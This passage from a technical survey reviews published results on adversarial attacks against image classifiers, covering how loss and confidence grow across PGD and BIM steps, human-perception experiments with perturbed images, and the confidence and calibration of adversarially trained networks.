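Whether the logit gap keeps growing when the perturbation has to stay small is a question that loss curves can answer. With two classes and a logit gap of $g$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$J = -\log p_y = \log(1+e^{g})$$

With two classes, the loss is almost equal to the gap $g$ when $g$ is large and positive. With more classes, the loss is also close to the gap once a single wrong class dominates. So when the loss levels off, the gap has stopped growing.

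Mądry and colleagues plotted this loss during PGD on ordinary networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, starting 20 runs at random points around the same image. In each run the loss rose fairly steadily and levelled off after a small number of steps. The final values were similar across runs, especially on CIFAR-10. The researchers' usual settings let each pixel value change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01, for MNIST, and by up to 8 brightness levels, in steps of 2, for CIFAR-10.

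This plateau has a different cause from the one in the ResNet-50 curves, where softmax had saturated. Here the gap itself had stopped growing because PGD had reached a local maximum of the loss within the budget. The two results don't conflict if BIM's unstated budget was large, or if the top logit rose without the gap growing.

To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts for each of five images per dataset, until the loss stopped increasing. The final losses were tightly concentrated, with no outliers, even though the perturbations from different starts were about as far apart as random points within the allowed limit and nearly at right angles to one another. Along a straight line between two perturbations, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Reaching a high loss therefore did not depend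 on a lucky start. Five images per dataset are a small sample, however, and the researchers concede that isolated, much higher maxima could exist where gradient methods don't find them.

They also compared one-step (FGSM) and many-step (PGD) attacks on CIFAR-10 by measuring the loss along the straight line from the original image to each attacked one. PGD took 100 steps of 0.3 levels. Near the original, the loss sometimes rose faster in the FGSM direction, but towards the edge of the budget it was always higher in the PGD direction. This agrees with the earlier explanation of why recomputing the gradient at each step helps.

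The effect on accuracy is large. These are the results for two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, a ResNet and a version ten times wider, on all 10,000 test images with a budget of 8 levels:

| Network | Unaltered | FGSM | FGSM after a small random change | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |

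Seven steps caused nearly all of the drop in accuracy, and another thirteen lowered it by only 0.4 and 0.6 percentage points. On MNIST, a single step cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%, though the budget of 0.3 allowed visible changes to the images.

### One step against many on ImageNet

In their physical-world paper, Kurakin and colleagues measured how attacks affected the accuracy, but not the confidence, of an undefended Inception v3 network. They used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and budgets from 2 to 128 brightness levels. FGSM halved the accuracy with a budget of only 2 levels. Accuracy changed little as the budget grew to 32 levels, then slowly fell to almost zero at 128. By that point, the researchers note, the noise makes the picture unrecognisable even to people, so the last part of the fall has little to do with subtle changes.

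Untargeted BIM did better than FGSM below 48 levels but stopped improving beyond that. The iterative attack aimed at the least likely class caused errors on most images even with small budgets. The iterative attacks also made finer changes and did not always use the whole budget.

A companion paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), gives the following exact accuracies for Inception v3 with ordinary training, again on the full validation set. The iterative attacks changed each pixel value by one level per step.

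| Attack | Unaltered | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| BIM, untargeted | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| BIM towards the least likely class | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

(The FGSM figures come from a network at an earlier point in training, so they are not strictly comparable with the rest.)

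The two attacks on the least likely class have the same target and budget, so comparing them isolates the benefit of recomputing the gradient at each step. At 2 levels, where the iterative attack takes only two or three steps, their results differ by 7.5 percentage points. At 16 levels and 20 steps, the gap is almost 29 points. The single-step attack even does slightly worse at 16 levels than at 8.

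Untargeted BIM never brings accuracy below about 26%, whereas untargeted PGD reduced it to less than 5% on CIFAR-10. Top-five accuracy counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the network's five most probable. At 16 levels it is 28.8%, only 2.9 points above the top-one accuracy. For nearly all images, then, the attack either failed or pushed the correct class out of the top five. Gradients that round to zero could produce this split, since the attack would leave the affected images unchanged. But Inception v3's default training uses label smoothing, which discourages the very large logit leads that cause this rounding. Neither paper establishes the cause of the split.

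The pattern appears in more than one network. Kurakin and colleagues used 1,000 images and a budget of 16 levels to attack two copies of Inception v3, a third with a different activation function, and the deeper Inception v4. FGSM produced error rates between 62% and 70%, untargeted BIM between 73% and 79%, and the least-likely-class attack 99% or 100%.

An error rate doesn't measure how confident the network was in its errors, especially with 1,000 classes. The physical-world paper has one piece of indirect evidence, from a test with printed photographs. For each attack and budget, Kurakin and colleagues needed 102 images that the network classified correctly before the attack and misclassified with at least 80% confidence after it. They found enough even at a budget of 2 levels, including with FGSM. This shows that such errors occur at very small budgets, but not how common they are.

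Both papers tie the number of steps to the budget, so the table does not show how accuracy falls from one step to the next within a single attack.

### Vision transformers and other recent models

The networks above are convolutional, mostly from before 2017. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers (ViTs), which cut the picture into patches and process them as a sequence. For ViTs, recent papers tend to report only accuracy after a fixed number of attack steps. In *Protego* (2025), a paper on detecting attacks, ten PGD steps of 2/255 with a budget of 0.0625, or about 16 levels, reduced the accuracy of three pretrained ViTs from 79.3%, 75.8% and 72.3% to 4.1%, 5.1% and 0.9%.

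*Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) tests both kinds of network. It also reports the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures in decibels how close the attacked image is to the original. A higher PSNR means the two images are closer.

| Network | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD | PSNR, FGSM | PSNR, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 67.3% | 15.5% | 0.01% | 14.5 | 38.0 |
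| ResNet-50 | 80.1% | 52.5% | 9.7% | 14.3 | 38.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.0% | 46.8% | 5.1% | 14.4 | 37.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 78.8% | 48.2% | 6.3% | 14.4 | 37.9 |

On the usual scale, 38 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about three brightness levels and 14.4 decibels to nearly 50. FGSM would then have made a far larger change but done far less damage. That difference is suspiciously large, because FGSM on JPEG-compressed images measures about 31 decibels in the same paper, or seven levels. In the more reliable comparison between networks, both vision transformers were about as vulnerable to PGD as ResNet-50.

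*SPOOF* (2025) tracks a vision transformer's confidence over the course of an attack, but the images are unrecognisable patterns rather than imperceptibly altered photographs. The attack uses queries instead of gradients to build patterns that a network assigns to a chosen class. For ViT-B/16, the median confidence in the target class reached 95% after 13,700 queries and eventually 99.6%, rising much faster than for AlexNet or ResNet-50. The target's lead over all other classes combined, as defined in the theory section, is 2.9 at 95% and 5.5 at 99.6%, so nearly doubling the lead added fewer than five percentage points. Confidence flattens as it does in the gradient attacks, but the number of queries does not indicate how many steps an imperceptible attack would need.

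Other recent work concerns what happens after the curve flattens. Each PGD step depends only on the current image, so if the image returns exactly to an earlier state, the attack repeats the same steps from there. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) therefore stops an attack once it detects such a cycle. For most of the ImageNet networks in the paper, including convolutional and transformer designs, this saved about 90% of the steps and gave exactly the same robust accuracy. Most of these networks were trained to resist attacks, so ordinary classifiers may behave differently.

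A run may also oscillate without improving. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) tested attacks on models that answer questions about pictures. With a fixed step size, the loss began to swing after 100 to 200 steps, and the attack alternated between success and failure. This observation is based on five examples, and the models generate text instead of choosing a class.

### How the choice of measurement changes the curve

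The measured trend across attack steps can depend on which quantity is reported and which images are included, as an invented example shows. Suppose a two-class network correctly classifies four images, with logit gaps of −1, −3, −5 and −5. Each attack step raises the first three gaps by 2 and leaves the fourth unchanged.

| Step | Mean probability of the wrong class, all images | Mean confidence, all images | Mean confidence, misclassified images only |
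|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2% | 91.8% | |
| 1 | 26.4% | 85.2% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 49.0% | 85.2% | 84.2% |
| 3 | 67.1% | 91.8% | 89.2% |
| 4 | 73.8% | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 5 | 75.0% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The average probability of the wrong class levels off at 75% because one of the four images keeps its correct label, although the network is almost certain of its mistakes on the other three. Mean confidence falls only to 85.2%, even though each of those three images passes through a tie on its way to the wrong label. Mean confidence is exactly the same before the attack, when all four labels are right, as after the third step, when three are wrong.

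Mean loss rises from 3.8 to 5.3 in the last step, while mean confidence gains about one percentage point. Converting a mean loss back into a probability is misleading. A loss of 5.3 on a single image means the right class has a probability of 0.5%, but across these four images that probability averages 25%. The loss has no upper limit, so the images with the widest gaps dominate its mean. A median, as in *SPOOF*, avoids this problem because converting it from probability to logit lead doesn't change which image lies in the middle.

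The choice of images also matters in the published studies. Goodfellow and colleagues' averages cover only misclassified digits, so they leave out the 10.6% of attacked digits that the maxout network still classified correctly. Kurakin and colleagues' accuracies cover every image, including the roughly 22% that Inception v3 misclassified before any attack. The 26% still classified correctly after untargeted BIM are therefore about a third of the images that the attack could have made the network misclassify. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, avoids this mixture by recording the mean loss at each of 20 PGD steps only for images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

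Step size affects how confidence appears to change with iterations. Starting from the original image, an attack needs at least eight steps to use a budget of 8 levels if each step is one level, but only four if each step is two, as in Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs. With their MNIST settings, it would need at least thirty steps to use the full budget. A plateau "after a few steps" can therefore mean that each pixel has moved by two levels or that it has reached its limit. PGD also starts by adding random noise, so the first value on its curve is the confidence for a slightly noisy image.

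## Experiments with human viewers

Researchers usually call an attack imperceptible because its perturbation budget is small, rather than because they have tested the images on viewers. The word can also mean three different things. The first is that viewers can't tell the altered image from the original. The second, a weaker claim, is that they may notice a change, such as faint grain, but still give the image its original label. The third is that the change doesn't influence their choices, even when they have to guess.

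Evidence against the third claim is also relevant to the first. If people's choices reliably depend on which version of an image they see, the perturbation affects them, whether or not they are aware of it.

### Can viewers see the change?

In the most direct test, people see both versions of an image and pick the altered one, so guessing is right 50% of the time. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports such a test with 30 pairs of face photographs per budget. Viewers performed at chance when the budget was 4 brightness levels and picked the altered photograph 60.8% of the time when it was 8. Assuming they guessed whenever they didn't see the change, they saw it in about a fifth of the pairs at the larger budget. However, the noise was meant to stop image generators from imitating a person, and noise that fools a classifier may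 look different.

Altered images are harder to detect without the original for comparison. In a test in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper on attacking models that describe pictures, participants labelled 50 single images, half of them altered, as perturbed or clean. They flagged 42% of the altered images when pixel values could change by up to 16 levels, and 27.4% when the limit was 8. These rates mean little without the share of clean images flagged by mistake, because someone who flagged 27% of images at random would score about the same on altered images. According to the paper, accuracy on clean images was also lower in the 8-level test.

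The answers that participants can choose from also affect the results. *IAP* (2025) tested adversarial patches, which alter only one area of an image, on 28 people with a background in machine learning. They detected the paper's own patches 4.2% of the time and a rival method's patches 94.5% of the time. But they could answer that both images looked clean, so the 4.2% also reflects how sure they wanted to be before choosing. If they had been forced to pick one, they would have scored about 50% by guessing. *SCOOTER* (2025), a protocol for such studies, replaces the yes-or-no question with a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real".

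On this evidence, a change of 4 levels can go unnoticed in a side-by-side comparison, 8 is near the threshold for being noticed, and the visibility of 16 depends on the attack. Researchers disagree about how large a change still counts as subtle. Mądry and colleagues usually allowed changes of up to 8 levels on CIFAR-10, while *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) showed its 330 survey participants an image at 8 levels as an example of a highly perturbed one.

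### What a pixel norm leaves out

Two changes can have the same norm and look different. Suppose one copy of a photograph is made 8 levels brighter everywhere, and in another copy each value moves up or down by 8 levels at random. As long as no value reaches black or white, the two changes have the same $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ norms, but the first looks like a slightly longer exposure and the second looks like grain.

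In an experiment from the paper on picture-describing models, ten participants each saw 40 altered images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16 levels. The researchers told participants that half of the images were altered and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. Participants chose 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because everyone had to choose half of the images, these figures show how noticeable the attacks were relative to one another, but not how often people would notice them.

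Part of the reason is that people notice changes more easily in flat areas, such as sky, than in textured ones, such as grass. A per-pixel limit allows the same change in both. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) instead uses a map of just noticeable differences, which estimates the smallest change a person can see at each pixel. The map also allows larger changes in blue than in red or green, because the eye is less sensitive to blue.

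Sharif and colleagues examined the suitability of pixel norms in a 2018 paper. A norm can give a small distance to images that people see as different, and a large distance to images that they would treat as the same. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compared handwritten digits and found a 7 and a 9 only 3.21 apart in $L_2$. Changing all 784 pixels of the 7 by 0.25, the budget at which he and his colleagues had found digits still easy to read, gives an $L_2$ distance of 7, so the noisy 7 is further from the original than the 9 is.

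Some researchers report perceptual measures of image similarity. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares a neural network's internal responses to the two images, and lower values mean greater similarity. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, cautions that such measures do not always match human judgement. LPIPS is also a questionable measure here because it relies on the kind of system under attack.

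*RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, shows how the measures change with the budget:

| Budget (levels) | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

For scale, *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measured an LPIPS of 0.006 for a nearly lossless JPEG copy, 0.074 for trimming two pixels and resizing, and 0.067 for its own attack at 8 levels. The attack was visible on close inspection in a minority of images. Neither paper calls its perturbations imperceptible.

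### Brief viewing

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether an attack on networks also causes people to make mistakes. They showed 38 participants photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by high-contrast patterns, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. They made the perturbations by attacking ten networks at once, changing each pixel value by up to 32 levels, a limit they chose so that the changes would be noticeable.

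As a control, the experimenters turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. This preserves its strength and general texture, but the flipped perturbations changed the answers of two networks not used in the attack on fewer than 1.5% of images. With the perturbations the right way up, attacks on these two networks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.

People made more errors with the attacked images than with the controls. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, give the increase in the error rate as 4 to 9 percentage points, with Cohen's *d* of 0.66. (Cohen's *d* is a difference in averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.)

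Some of these errors may have occurred because the noise hid important details. When Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit for cats and dogs, 50 new participants still misclassified 13.5% of the attacked images and 8.9% of the controls. Hidden details are a harder explanation to apply to another test by Elsayed and colleagues, in which participants had to answer "cat" or "dog" when shown, for example, an aeroplane altered towards "dog" with a budget of 40 levels. Participants chose the attacker's class significantly more than half the time, and noise that only hid details would not favour either answer.

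Response times roughly indicate how sure people were. When the correct answer was available, participants tended to respond more slowly to attacked images than to the others, although only two of the comparisons were statistically significant. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the mixture of true and false features made people less confident. A network, by contrast, becomes more confident when an attack moves an image well past the point where two classes score equally.

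### Forced choices at small budgets

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and reduced the budgets to 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. In each of three experiments, about 390 people saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class. The class could be unrelated to the photograph. For example, people might be asked which of two versions of an omelette photograph looked more like a cat.

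In one experiment, the researchers altered one copy of an image towards one class and the other towards a second, then asked viewers about each class in separate blocks. Viewers' choices changed with the question, so they weren't just picking the clearer picture. The average shift in the attacker's favour was 5 to 7 percentage points and grew with the perturbation budget.

Even at 2 levels, participants chose the copy favoured by the attack 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing and 85.3% for a network not used to make the images. The effect on people was statistically reliable but small (*d* = 0.18). That *d* would probably be larger with more questions per person. With a 2-point shift, it implies a standard deviation of about 11 points between participants, and random guessing alone would produce about 10 points if each person's 96 main trials were divided equally among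 the four budgets.

These results contradict the claim that small perturbations do not influence people, but support the claim that people keep the original label. When participants classified single altered images, they made relatively few errors even at 16 levels. It is less clear whether the alterations were imperceptible, because in a control test for one of the experiments, the attacked copies looked more distorted than copies with a mirrored perturbation, though distortion did not explain people's choices.

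The attack was also unusually well suited to influencing other viewers, because it targeted six networks at once and had to work when the picture was rotated, resized or shifted. An ordinary PGD attack on one network may affect people less.

### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people could identify the wrong label a network had given an image when they chose from a list of options. They recruited 1,800 participants for eight experiments and did not use the brief displays that Elsayed and colleagues had used. In seven experiments participants guessed the machine's label, and in the other they labelled the images themselves.

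The authors emphasised how many participants agreed with the machine more often than chance, between 81% and 98% depending on the experiment. This makes the agreement sound stronger than it was. With 48 possible labels, someone who matched the machine on only two of 48 images counted as above chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated the average agreement instead:

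| Images | Options | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense patterns, machine's label or a random one | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Nonsense patterns, machine's first or second choice | 2 | 61.6% | 50% |
| Nonsense patterns, guessing the machine's label | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Nonsense patterns, participant's own label | 48 | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
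| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small noisy patch | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
| Rendered objects with altered surfaces | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

Dujmović and colleagues also gave people alternative labels that were harder to rule out. For a glowing orange curve that a network labelled "volcano", the other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across ten such patterns, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. The network's confidence was above 99% for each pattern. People therefore seem to have used features such as colour and curvature to eliminate unlikely answers, rather than recognising the object the network named.

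Zhou and Firestone tested no images with imperceptible changes. Some of their images never looked like a familiar object, and the altered photographs, digits and objects had visible noise or textures. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the well-known panda image, even when forced to choose.

### Perturbations made with robust networks

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found much larger effects by changing the network that produced the perturbations. They used PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on adversarially trained versions of it. Their 119 participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds gave similar results.

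Perturbations from the ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. Perturbations with an $L_2$ budget of 30 from a network adversarially trained at a budget of 3 led participants to give a different label from the original about 90% of the time. When the perturbations targeted a particular class, participants chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for random answers. Blending in a real photograph of the target class, within the same budget, had no such effect.

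An $L_2$ norm of 30, spread over 150,528 colour values, amounts to a typical change of about 20 brightness levels per value, and some values may change by much more. In the detection tests, viewers often noticed perturbations of only 16 levels. Gaziv and colleagues call their changes low-norm because 30 is small compared with 130, the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs. Their results should not be read as evidence about invisible changes.

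If nearly all viewers assign an altered image of a dog to another class, a network that does the same is not obviously wrong. The experiment shows that a perturbation with a modest pixel norm can change what an image means to people. It is weaker evidence that people and networks make the same mistakes. The perturbation also had to be about twice as large to reduce participants' accuracy as much as a similarly trained network's.

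*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) suggests that robustness does not make a network classify images entirely as people do. In the experiment, 60 participants each classified 168 images. They agreed with one another 81.3% of the time and with the models 67.3% of the time. Each of the four classifiers tested agreed with people at near-chance rates on images made to target a particular classifier.

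### Visibility and the number of steps

These experiments varied the size of the perturbation, the viewing time or the network. None showed people the same image after successive steps of one attack, so how visibility changes with iterations has to be inferred mostly from how the attacks work.

Under an $L_\infty$ budget, extra attack steps raise the largest possible change to a pixel value only until it reaches the limit. Later steps can still alter how many pixels are at the limit and what pattern those pixels form.

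Suppose each step is one level and the budget is 16. After 20 steps, a pixel value that always moves in the same direction has changed by 16 levels, the full budget, while one that moves in a random direction at each step has typically changed by about 4.5. Most real iterative attacks should fall between these cases, whereas FGSM uses the full 16 at once. This would explain why Kurakin and colleagues found that iterative attacks made finer changes and did not always use the whole budget.

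The researchers' settings also affect this relationship. Elsayed and colleagues used steps of two levels and enlarged any perturbation whose largest change fell short of the budget, so stopping earlier did not make that largest change smaller. Gaziv and colleagues used 2,000 steps of length 2 for their largest $L_2$ budget of 50, although 25 such steps in a straight line would cover that distance. The extra steps could improve the pattern within the same budget. Rearranging the pattern can make a change easier or harder to see, for instance by moving it from grass to sky.

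Without a limit on perturbation size, changes can accumulate until they are obvious, as they could in Ozbulak and colleagues' unconstrained images. An attack that penalises perturbation size, such as Carlini and Wagner's, can instead make the change smaller in later steps.

If BIM changed each pixel value by one level per step in Ozbulak and colleagues' 2019 experiment, the network became nearly certain after a change about as large as those that viewers could not detect in the face photographs.

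### Human choices and network confidence

A human choice rate of 52% and a network confidence of 99% are different quantities, because the first is the share of answers given by many people and the second comes from one network's logits for one image. Zhou and Firestone suggest that applying softmax to people's votes on the static-like patterns could also produce high "confidence". For example, multiplying vote shares of 0.52 and 0.48 by a scale factor of 115 before applying softmax gives the leading option 99%.

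However, softmax does not change which option ranks first. For at least three quarters of the 48 nonsense patterns, the machine's label was not the most popular human answer among the 48 options. People classifying Veerabadran and colleagues' altered photographs also mostly kept the original label at a perturbation of 16 levels, so rescaling their votes would raise confidence in the right answer. The small human effects show that people are somewhat sensitive to these perturbations, but the main difference between people and machines remains, because none of these experiments found an imperceptible change that made most viewers mislabel a photograph.

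## Measurements on defended networks

Most people give a photograph the same label after its colour values change by a few brightness levels. Adversarial training, the min-max problem from the opening section, tries to make a network do the same by lowering the loss at the worst perturbation an attack can find. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) writes the attack as a function of the network, $A_\epsilon(f_\theta, x, y)$, because the worst perturbation changes with the network's parameters. The attack therefore has to be repeated throughout training.

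### Why the loss rises more slowly

For a linear classifier with two classes, the attack's problem has an exact solution. If the label $y$ is +1 or −1 and the score is $w^\top x + b$, the loss at the worst allowed point is

$$\log\big(1 + e^{\,\varepsilon \|w\|_1 - y(w^\top x + b)}\big)$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. (The version printed by Goodfellow and colleagues has the right sign only for $y = +1$.) The term $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ is the εmn of the theory section, the amount by which an attack raises the logit gap. Ordinary training lowers the loss only by improving the gap on the original image. Adversarial training can also lower it by shrinking $\|w\|_1$, so that each attack step moves the gap less. In a deep network, the sum of the absolute values of the gap's local gradient plays the same role.

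The attack raises the gap by a total of 11.8 in the theory section's worked example and by 1.2 in an invented defended network.

| Step | Ordinary: gap | Loss | Wrong class | Defended: gap | Loss | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | 0.02 | 2% | −2.0 | 0.13 | 12% |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.04 | 87% | −1.4 | 0.22 | 20% |
| 6 | 7.8 | 7.81 | 99.96% | −0.8 | 0.37 | 31% |

The attack does not change the defended network's label. If the network's gap had started at −0.5, the same attack would have raised it to 0.7 and caused an error, but with a confidence of 67% rather than 99.96%.

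Adversarial training also favours lower confidence in general. Suppose a network can classify only 60% of a group of similar images correctly once they are attacked. If it gives its answer a probability of 0.99 every time, its average loss on the group is 1.85, because each confident error adds a large loss. The average loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the probability is 0.6. In ordinary training, the loss is also lowest when the probability matches the accuracy, but a large network can learn to classify nearly all of its unaltered training images correctly, which pushes its confidence towards 100%.

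### The first results

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on an equal mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss after one FGSM step. On handwritten digits with the visible budget of 0.25, this reduced the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. The defended network's average confidence on the attacked digits it misclassified was still 81.4%, compared with 97.6% for the undefended network. The two averages cover different digits, since the defended network presumably misclassified the hardest ones.

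The 17.9% error rate probably underestimates the defended network's weakness. FGSM images computed on the original network caused the defended one to misclassify 19.6% of digits. An attacker who can see the defended network's own gradients should do at least as well as one who uses another network's, so the defended network's gradients seem to have been a poor guide to its weak points. The paper doesn't report a test with an iterative attack.

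Adversarial training, together with a larger network and a different rule for when to stop training, reduced the error rate on unaltered digits from 0.94% to an average of 0.78%. On photographs, adversarial training usually increases the error rate on unaltered images.

### Are defended networks less overconfident?

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues made the largest direct comparison in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022). They compared 71 defended networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with networks of the same design trained without attacks. They defined overconfidence as mean confidence in wrong predictions, and measured it on unaltered images, on images altered by PGD, and on images altered by Square Attack, a black-box method that makes random changes until the label flips.

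On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the defended networks were less overconfident in all of these conditions. Under PGD, many ordinary networks were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. The AUROC of confidence is the chance that a correct prediction has higher confidence than an incorrect one. For two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, it fell from 0.90 and 0.93 on unaltered images to 0.09 and 0.28 under PGD. Four defended networks of the same two designs had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.98 under PGD, but slightly lower AUROCs than the ordinary networks on unaltered images.

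Under Square Attack, the same two ordinary networks had AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.91. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that the defended networks have overfitted to gradient attacks like those used in training, since their advantage is much smaller against an unfamiliar attack. Another possible explanation is the stopping rule, since an attack that stops when the label flips leaves the top two classes nearly tied.

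The paper's calibration figures are less reliable. It reports a mean expected calibration error (ECE) on unaltered CIFAR-10 images of 0.67 for ordinary networks and 0.19 for defended ones. ECE is usually the average difference between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence. By that definition, a network that is right about 95% of the time and nearly always has confidence close to 100% can have an ECE of only about 0.05. The paper defines ECE with an adjustable exponent, so its figures may not be ordinary averages.

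On CIFAR-100 under PGD, the defended networks had a higher mean ECE than the ordinary ones (0.23 against 0.22), although Grabinski and colleagues describe it as significantly lower in the table's caption. They warn that ECE means little when nearly all predictions are wrong, because it then reduces to average confidence. For the ordinary networks, that average would be 22%, which would contradict the paper's plots, where these networks are highly confident in their errors under PGD.

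An ordinary WideResNet-70-16 used for comparison classified 87.9% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, while a defended network of the same design classified 91.1% correctly. The researchers trained the ordinary networks without extra data, even where the defended network had used some, so the differences in confidence may not be due to adversarial training alone.

### Lower confidence is not always better calibration

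*FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022), also led by Grabinski, shows how much the result depends on the method of adversarial training. It lists confidence in correct answers on unaltered images and in wrong answers under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard combination of four attacks. TRADES, MART and AWP are later variants of adversarial training.

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Confidence when right, unaltered | Confidence when wrong, attacked |
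|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 97.9% |
| FGSM, stopped early | 82.9% | 11.8% | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| PGD | 83.1% | 40.4% | 56.6% | 75.0% |
| TRADES | 81.5% | 46.9% | 53.9% | 50.5% |
| MART | 55.5% | 8.6% | 24.4% | 50.2% |
| AWP | 82.6% | 49.4% | 88.8% | 38.0% |

Every defended network was less confident in its errors than the ordinary one, but the PGD and MART networks were more confident in their errors on attacked images than in their correct answers on unaltered ones. TRADES and AWP had similar accuracy but very different confidence. The results can't be used to rank the methods, because they come from the paper's own training runs, which according to the paper may differ from the original ones. AutoAttack also isn't designed to maximise confidence in every wrong answer, and an attack that was might produce higher figures in the last column.

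In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) measured the calibration of 326 ImageNet networks on unaltered images only. Eleven of them were adversarially trained and had ordinary counterparts for comparison. Adversarial training slightly increased the average calibration error, from 0.0056 to 0.0068, though the evidence was weak (*p* < 0.2). Across all 326 networks, they found no significant correlation between robustness and calibration. They combined two calibration measures, so their values can't be compared with Grabinski and colleagues'.

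A network can have lower confidence but a higher calibration error if it has become underconfident, and another set of measurements suggests that many defended networks have. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) studied 19 defended CIFAR-10 networks. Excluding four networks with unusual confidence, the average confidence was about 67%, apparently on unaltered images. In Grabinski and colleagues' list, networks from the same papers classify between 83% and 91% of unaltered images correctly. A confidence of 67% is therefore too low for unaltered images, but it is close to the networks' accuracy under attack, which was between 44% and 63% in Schwinn and colleagues' strongest test. This is roughly what one would expect if adversarial training adjusts confidence to attacked images rather than to unaltered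 ones.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

Defended networks still misclassify many attacked images. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench correctly classified 93.68% of unaltered images and 73.71% of images attacked with a budget of 8 levels, so the attack raised its error rate from about 6% to 26%. The top CIFAR-100 network correctly classified 75.22% of unaltered images and 42.66% of attacked ones. The leaderboard does not list the networks' confidence in their errors.

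*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) averaged the results of all 186 defended networks in four of the leaderboard's categories and estimated how much ordinary accuracy they had lost compared with undefended networks of the same or similar design.

| Dataset and budget | Networks | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Cost in ordinary accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
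| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

About half of the comparisons use a related design because no figure was available for the exact one. When Bunzel left those out, the drop on CIFAR-100 shrank to 14.0 points, while the other drops changed by half a point or less. The averages also include many older networks. Even so, attacks within these budgets succeed often enough that the confidence of a defended network's errors matters in practice.

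### The rise of the loss, step by step

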